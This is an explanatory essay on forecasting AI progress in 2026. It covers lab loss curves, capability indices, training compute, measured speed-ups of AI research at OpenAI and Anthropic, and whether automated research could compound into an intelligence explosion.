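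The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. He also relays a concern about tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was. That might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

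Anthropic's curve also became steeper. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. 机器之心 gives these values for the second half of 2026, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
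| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model it has released. By November, its staff were using an even better model, which scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Outsiders at that time had to extrapolate to estimate how good Claude could be in early 2027, while Anthropic employees could try the new model on real tasks.

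The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 therefore doesn't mean its model is three times as good as OpenAI's, which has a loss of 0.732. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The values can also depend on technical choices, such as how quickly a lab shrinks the model's adjustments near the end of training. Testing both companies' models on the same text would remove most of the difference in data, but the companies would still have to correct for their different tokenizers. This matters less to forecasters than it might seem, because the trend within one company's models is informative on its own.

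### Why a lower loss need not mean a better model

Kaplan used both companies' data to show how far loss and capability can diverge. The AECI scores here are rounded, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
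| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

RL accounts for these gaps, because labs measure pretraining loss before RL begins. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI started from the same pretrained model or very similar ones. It then used RL to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but did not get that kind of RL, and it scored 12 points lower than o3.

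Pretraining still matters. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A lab that knows only its next model's loss can therefore expect a certain minimum capability, to which RL may add a little or a lot.

The unreleased Claude model from August fits the same pattern. It had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less on AECI. The difference is small and might be noise. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have finished the August model's later training, or Opus 5.5 may have had more effective RL. Anthropic's staff presumably know which explanation is right, but outsiders can't tell from the published charts.

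AECI is an imperfect common scale because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in their public configurations, which probably favours Claude. This affects comparisons between the two companies' models more than comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3.

Even within one company, nobody has a stable rate for converting loss into capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast as before, while indicators of its models' capabilities showed no equivalent acceleration. Researchers do not agree on why. It may be partly because both scales are somewhat arbitrary, so a capability index need not move in proportion to loss. A forecaster who saw only the loss curve and assumed that capability progress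 would speed up sevenfold would have been badly wrong.

Outsiders can see some of the overall effect of reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning models and other models, and found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Most of that evidence came from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such checks make RL easier, so progress may have been slower in subjects without them.

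Public scores are much less useful for determining when a particular lab began to benefit from RL. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale RL later. If so, some of its recent acceleration might come from the same gains OpenAI had already made, and would be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's training records would be a good test of this explanation, because they should show how much RL each model received and when.

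### How much computation the models took

The published loss curves show dates but not training computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for OpenAI's plot with computation on the horizontal axis. That would help because a falling loss could mean that a company is paying for bigger runs or has found better methods, and these have different implications for how long the trend can last.

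Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes these low totals to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more than computation to the recent growth in capabilities. He expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it to run experiments and generate training data.

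At least one outside estimate changed within hours. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov based this on the likely hardware and on what the models would cost to run at Anthropic's prices. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov instead assumed half as many chips and a more precise number format that runs at about half the speed, which together imply about a quarter of the original estimate, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

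*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates from outside the labs that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, that fourfold error in training computation equals about nine months of efficiency progress. The rate also helps explain how a relatively small run could produce a frontier model, since 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 would achieve as much as 6 × 10²⁶ a year earlier.

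Kaplan's disclosure may mean that outsiders have also underestimated efficiency gains. Researchers estimate efficiency by comparing a model's capability with the computation that went into it. If public computation figures for recent models were too high, those models gained more capability per operation than outsiders thought. The size of any correction depends on which models a study used and how far off their figures were.

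Other public evidence suggests smaller gains. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of publicly released models and mapped the best score that developers could reliably achieve with a given amount of computation. This limit stayed stable over time for most tasks, but not for mathematical reasoning. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year on all tasks, the limit should have risen. The gains may have been concentrated in subjects like mathematics, or the leading labs may have kept their best methods out of the models in the study. A lab would need little compute to investigate this. It could train small models with last year's methods and this year's and compare the results.

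The correction has limits too. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, and Nesov thinks the larger ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The correction also changed outsiders' beliefs about how Anthropic had made its models, but not about how good they were, because anyone could already test the released ones. The main consequence for timelines is that forecasters who had attributed Claude's progress mostly to ever-larger runs now have to attribute more of it to better methods, and should worry less that a shortage of chips for a single run would stop that progress.

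### How far ahead the data reaches

A lab can measure almost everything a forecaster would want to know about a finished model's capabilities. After release, though, customers can find uses and faults that internal tests missed.

The capability of a model still in training is less certain. The lab can compare the model's loss with the loss it predicted from small runs, so a large shortfall would show up early. The effect of RL is harder to predict, because it depends on which tasks the lab chooses and how well it designs the rewards. Two models with equal losses can end up more than 20 points apart on AECI, as GPT-4o and o3 did. Staff may have run the same RL on smaller models, which would give them a rough idea of its effect.

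Before a run starts, the most useful private facts are its planned size and the compute multipliers the lab has already found. Anthropic announced at the end of November that it was postponing pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov had expected that model to take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations and now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷, another fourfold revision. Nesov also suspects that new methods from 2026 have a combined multiplier of about 3, and that the strongest unreleased Claude may be one of the first models to use them. Anthropic's planners can check all of these guesses against internal data.

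Lab staff lose most of their forecasting advantage when a model needs a method nobody has found. A scaling law describes what happens when a lab does more of the same thing, so it can badly miss the effect of a new method. At OpenAI, the loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet reasoning models transformed what the company could sell. At the end of 2025, extending the old trend would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.02 during 2026, but the loss fell several times as much. Staff who had seen the new methods work in small experiments could have anticipated both changes. Before those experiments, even they could not have predicted the changes from the loss curve.

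Pachocki, who is in as good a position as anyone to see the next such change, writes only that a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

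Dating that forecast requires assuming a rate of progress. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026 to 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around March. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 around spring 2028 and 0.68 around spring 2029. OpenAI should be able to tell from its small runs which pace is more realistic for its next model, but it is less likely to learn from them which abilities the model will have at those losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked about the published curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

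Lab data probably reaches about a year ahead, covering the finished models, the one in training and the one in planning. How much it helps forecasters depends on the date they predict and their reasons for it. A forecast of an Automated Coder in 2027 is largely a claim about methods the labs already have, and they could test much of it now. If someone instead expects it in 2035 because models will need a new way to learn on the job, their forecast depends on research that has not happened yet. Better scores from the next models without the new method could weaken that forecast, but disappointing scores would not show when somebody will find the method.

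## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

New training methods should arrive sooner if AI is speeding up the research that produces them. In 2026, labs, their staff and outside researchers gave many estimates of this speedup, ranging from barely above 1x to 52x. Much of the spread comes from mixing up three quantities.

Agent activity is how much AI researchers use and how much the AI produces, such as hours of running time or lines of code. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than they would without it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster models improve than they did in an earlier period. Labs can count agent activity automatically, but timelines depend mostly on progress speed-up.

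Research activity, useful output and the pace of model development can change by different amounts at once. For example, a researcher who used to test two versions of an idea in a week might now have agents test ten, a fivefold increase in activity. If the extra eight versions were unlikely to work, the researcher's useful output may have risen by half. If the best version then has to wait a month for a training run, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

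### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of agent activity inside a lab. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked.

Spending on coding agents also rose quickly. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August the median was more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth a day.

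However, an agent-workday is not worth a human workday, because an agent can spend hours watching a training run that a person would have glanced at twice. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, it found notable growth in monitoring runs and technical help, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Spending is a flawed measure for a similar reason. It rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or let an agent try the same task for longer, whether or not they get more done.

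The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began tracking this in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Brinsa (2026) also points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping.

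OpenAI's evidence about internal technical support is more convincing. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Agents seem to have taken over some work that people used to do.

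OpenAI doesn't claim that its research is three times as fast. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Computing power may also become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's best-known activity measure is code per engineer, which has risen eightfold, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how large the gain could be, but presents the result as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree with it (Kwa, 2026).

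Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also choose experiments, interpret results, write and talk to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding took half of their time before AI and that AI does nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, research output is then

Y = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, which is still a large labour uplift.

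This formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code. Nobody knows how well they can do this, so Kwa varied the assumption. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is low if code and other work are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and high if one can replace the other.

| σ | Code written per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
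|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on whether code can replace other work, because the eightfold rise in code implies a different coding speedup in each case. If code is not much use on its own, researchers will spend less time on it as it gets easier to write. Total code can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain per hour produces the same total.

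Kwa can also rule out the most pessimistic case, in which every piece of research needs a fixed ratio of code to other work. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the job would then take up all of the researchers' time.

The calculation treats all lines of code as equal. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for this reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the uncertainty was wide. If Anthropic's code is inflated by that much, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the labour uplift is around 2.

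Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models do not seem to be much wordier than older ones.

Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's task dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, and people may write too much of it because coding with AI is fun.

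Kwa's central estimate after these corrections is about 2.5. It would be higher if AI also speeds up the half of the job that isn't coding. A speed-up of just 1.3 times there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

Anthropic could narrow this range with data it already has or could easily collect. Staff time records would show whether researchers now spend 17% or 83% of their time coding, and reviewers could compare old and new code that does the same job. This would give a better estimate of labour uplift, but Anthropic would still have to work out how much faster its models were improving.

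The same goes for Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code. It measures how much faster a piece of code runs after AI improves it. If that code accounted for a fifth of a project's time, running it 52 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.24 times as fast.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys of researchers avoid the problem with counting code, because respondents can consider all of their work when judging how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four.

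Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the true labour uplift is very unlikely to be 4x. Its author's best guess, held with low confidence, was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. A true uplift of 4x would have moved the author's median forecast for an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away, so the forecast depended heavily on whether one staff survey was accurate.

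There are good reasons to discount such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. That was partly because they were inexperienced with the tools, which is not true of Anthropic's staff in 2026. But the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers are difficult to get.

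Even a careful respondent might struggle to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. AI changes which tasks people take on, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out, so measuring how much faster a company does its current work can mislead. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has done that task 18 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher might have drawn a rough graph in ten minutes and learned the same thing.

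The natural alternative would be a controlled trial that assigns some tasks to people who may use AI and others to people who may not. METR tried to continue its trials, but they became unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and that one developer finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

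The trial suggested an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo weighed this result with Anthropic's survey and other evidence, and chose a median estimate of 2 for coding uplift. Neither the trial nor the survey was reliable enough to settle the question alone.

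Published estimates of labour uplift vary widely, even after allowing for their dates. The first row in the table comes from users who relied heavily on Claude. People debated their answers in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan. The outside estimates for early 2026 come from the 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI* and cover only research engineering.

| Period | Basis | Labour uplift |
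|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's heavy users, median answer | 2 |
| Start of 2026 | Outside estimate | 1.4 |
| Early 2026, before Mythos | Outside estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic staff, median answer | 4 |
| Spring 2026 | Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | 2.5 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, average in informal polls | 12 |

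Staff consistently gave higher numbers than outsiders. The 12 came from Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji reactions on how much the most capable internal model helped them. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Measuring the models instead

METR took a more direct approach with Anthropic and examined how fast its models were improving. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Besides about fifteen interviews, internal scores and records of AI use, METR had data on pretraining and RL, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, as a passage quoted by Mowshowitz shows. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

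The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI relies on item response theory, a method also used in many school exams. It gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing the values that best explain which models did well on which tests. In a simple version, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and a higher chance as its ability increases. Because the method accounts for difficulty, models don't all have to take the same tests. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

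To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. They then divide the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose 14 points a year before that date and 26.6 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR obtained a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include in the fit and which statistical assumptions to make.

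When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. One important assumption was how task difficulty is distributed, and according to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption affects the result because ability has no natural unit. If the best models pass nearly every test, few hard questions remain to show how far apart they are, so the estimated gaps between them depend more on the assumption. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

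So the measurement alone would be compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgment also drew on other internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

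### Twice as fast as what

METR compared the recent pace with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period of about 19 months. News reports sometimes simplified this comparison. For example, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The industry was already progressing quickly during METR's baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a month after the baseline begins. If Anthropic sped up as much as the industry did in 2024, doubling its pace again would bring it to nearly four times the industry's pace in 2022 and 2023.

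But Anthropic may have sped up only in late 2025, perhaps because it began large-scale RL later than OpenAI. In that case the baseline was slow for a leading lab, and some of the doubling might come from catching up. That part of the acceleration would end once Anthropic caught up, so it would be weak evidence about the pace of progress in 2027.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered:

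- The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low. A baseline that makes past progress look slower than it was also exaggerates the acceleration, and 1.4 would then be closer to the truth.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Such tuning raises scores more than it raises ability, so including the other developers could distort the comparison. The 1.9 would then be the better guide to Anthropic's own progress.

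Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic could test the first by running its 2024 models on current benchmarks with the same tools and settings it uses for new models. The second is harder to test from inside one company because it depends on how OpenAI, Google and others trained their models. Anthropic's internal tests also overlap little with public ones, which makes any comparison across developers less reliable.

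The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 also depends on what someone is forecasting. The fastest company matters most for predicting when the first company will automate AI research. For predicting how good the best available AI will be, a temporary burst of progress at one company matters less if that company was behind the others when the burst began.

### What the unreleased models added

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already published an estimate of its acceleration, about 1.7, in the system card for a new Claude Haiku model. The estimate rose to about 1.9 with the recent internal models included, according to Mowshowitz.

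This comparison is the closest available to a direct measure of what private data points add, and the addition looks modest. A rise of 0.2 is small compared with METR's confidence interval, and even smaller compared with the range across analysis choices. Anthropic produced one estimate and METR the other, so some of the difference may come from their methods rather than the internal models. The later date may also account for some of it.

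The unreleased models mattered more for the shape of the trend, because their scores made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a single jump with Mythos. The two imply different futures even if they give the same average for the past year. After a single jump, progress over the next year would return to the old rate, about half of what a lasting doubling would bring.

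METR also learned when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, so it could place models that the company never released on the same timeline as the rest. These dates also show when a model could begin to help with research on its successor, which may be well before the public hears of the earlier model.

### How much faster the researchers must be

To double the pace of AI progress, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity by much more than a factor of two, because their labour is only one of several inputs. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate the required increase.

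Suppose training computation triples each year and efficiency improves sixfold, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grows 18-fold. Progress twice as fast would mean an 18-fold gain every six months, or 324-fold in a year. If training computation still only triples, efficiency has to improve 108-fold in that year. This would take about 2.6 years at the old pace, so efficiency has to improve about 2.6 times as fast. Cotra's estimate for this step is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

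Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore estimates a labour uplift of about 4 to 9 when progress doubles.

The uplift then has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months of accelerated progress, Anthropic's researchers might need an uplift of around 10 to sustain the new pace. She means the equivalent of giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. Having ten times as many researchers would not be enough, because they would get in each other's way.

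Her estimate is close to the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls, which surprises her. The agreement would be more impressive if other researchers used the same conversion.

| Source | Labour uplift | Resulting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using a formula from Greenblatt | 2.8 | 1.77 |
| Kwa, using the same formula | 3.5 | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 4 | 1.75 |
| Cotra | About 10 | 2 |

In the formula Kwa uses, the speed-up of research and development is the labour uplift raised to the power of 0.55, if computing power stays the same. An uplift of 12 would then make research about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. By Cotra's reasoning, the same uplift would produce roughly the doubling METR found. Whether the polls support METR's result or suggest that the staff are exaggerating therefore depends on how much labour a doubling requires.

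The conversion also explains how Anthropic could call its acceleration small while Kwa called the uplift large. In April, the company's system card for Mythos Preview put AI's contribution "well short of" a lasting doubling of overall progress. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold labour uplift a few months later is consistent with this, because the formula converts it to an overall speed-up of only about 1.7.

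### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A lab can improve its models faster for many reasons other than help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This finding is valuable because computation was an obvious rival explanation and outsiders had been getting Anthropic's training computation wrong.

METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra pace, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic was then progressing at twice the baseline pace, it would still have progressed at about 1.2 times the baseline without AI's contribution.

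Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The two researchers may both be right about their own teams. Hiring and AI can also make each other more useful, since new employees can contribute sooner if Claude explains the code to them, and a larger team has more ideas for Claude to implement. When that happens, no single percentage correctly divides the credit between them.

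AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions might come soon. A forecaster who expects an automated researcher in 2027 would want to know what those signs were, because better assistance for people could produce a doubling without bringing full automation close.

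### What remains uncertain to people with access

Anthropic's August assessment shows how little access to private data can settle. Publicly, the company said AI had a significant effect on its research but sped it up by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

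METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold despite having much of the same information, which is unsurprising when the uncertainty about the acceleration runs from about 1.3 to 3.

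Anthropic's data makes it hard to argue that AI is having a negligible effect on the company's progress. Anyone who believed this in July would need to explain why several successive models scored higher, without appealing to larger training runs. The data is much less helpful for distinguishing a 1.3x speed-up from a 3x one. Measured at its old pace, Anthropic would make about four extra months of progress per year with a 1.3x speed-up and two extra years with a 3x speed-up.

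Data from more internal models will narrow this range, since a slope is easier to estimate from a longer series. A few more months of data could also show whether progress has accelerated as much at the other developers as at Anthropic. Better scores would not show how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, which METR also considers uncertain.

AI's share of the acceleration may stay uncertain for longer, even inside Anthropic. Measuring it would require knowing how fast the company would have progressed over the same year without AI, which no log can show. The company could in principle make some randomly chosen teams work without Claude for several months. But it would lose research time during intense competition, and METR's experience with its trials suggests that many researchers would refuse.

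## Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If Anthropic's pace of research doubles, the faster research might produce AI that speeds up research even more, so that the pace keeps rising. Or the company might use up the easy gains sooner and run short of computing power for experiments, and the pace would level off or fall back. The two outcomes could look much the same for the first year or so.

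*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Even a lab that had automated all its research might not meet this standard if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

Compounding matters less for a milestone that is already close. Lifland and colleagues assumed progress would continue at its recent rate and forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Their full model, which includes further automation, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Part of that gap comes from a different assumption about how good AI's research judgement already is. Forecasts of superintelligence depend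 much more on compounding. A simple model by Davidson, which the group also used, puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if the feedback loop can run on software improvements alone.

### What a doubling requires

Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace now requires a labour uplift of about 10 depends on assumptions that internal data could help check. If METR is right about the doubling and AI's part in it, and training compute is growing no faster than before, efficiency has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra weights labour and experiment compute equally and assumes that growth in experiment compute has not sped up either, so the labour uplift has to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 by assuming that hiring has kept its old pace while ideas have become harder to find.

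The result is sensitive to the equal weights on labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what labs spend on research. With that weight, the labour uplift would have to be the cube of the efficiency figure, or 8 to 27. With equal weights, but twice as much compute for experiments as the old trend would have given Anthropic, an uplift of 2 to 4.5 would be enough.

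Cotra's last step implies that if AI stayed exactly as helpful as it is today, Anthropic's progress would slow from its doubled pace towards the old rate. AI's help would have to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace, and grow even faster for progress to accelerate further.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI can supply much more research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Kwa varied σ in his estimate of the gains from coding.

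Suppose a lab has one unit of compute for experiments, and labour and compute have equal weight. With σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, output is √(labour × compute). With σ = 0.5, it is 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute). The table also includes σ = 0.83, a value from Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*.

| Labour uplift | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.83 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
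|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.77 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.99 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

At an uplift of 2, the highest and lowest outputs differ by only 6%, which is far too little to measure in a real lab. At an uplift of 100, they differ fivefold. Records from the years when AI helped only a little are therefore almost no use for predicting which formula will describe a lab full of automated researchers.

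Larger uplifts make a partial test possible. With σ = 0.5, a lab's research output can't more than double unless its compute also grows. If compute doubled, output could rise at most fourfold. Interpreting a 2.5-fold rise in output therefore requires knowing how the lab's compute changed.

This matters for Anthropic now because Cotra's calculation implies that efficiency is improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, and nearly all of that range is above the limit for σ = 0.5. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but other inputs could have been, and Davidson mentions hiring and experiment compute. Anthropic's records of how it divided its compute could largely settle whether a formula with such a low limit is still tenable.

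They would be much less useful for choosing between σ = 1 and σ = 0.83. A 2.5-fold rise in output requires a labour uplift of 6.3 if σ = 1 and 7.7 if σ = 0.83, and nobody can measure labour uplift that precisely. Yet the rise in output has no upper limit if σ = 1, while it can't exceed 32-fold if σ = 0.83. Davidson draws a similar conclusion from METR's findings. He thinks they count against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but don't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

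Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which is high enough to make an explosion driven by software alone plausible.

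However, labs may instead have bought more compute because, as their best models grew, they needed larger experiments to find out what would work at that size. When Whitfill and Wu used the same 27 observations but counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a lab could run, instead of its total compute, their estimate fell to about zero. Labour would then be almost useless without more experiments.

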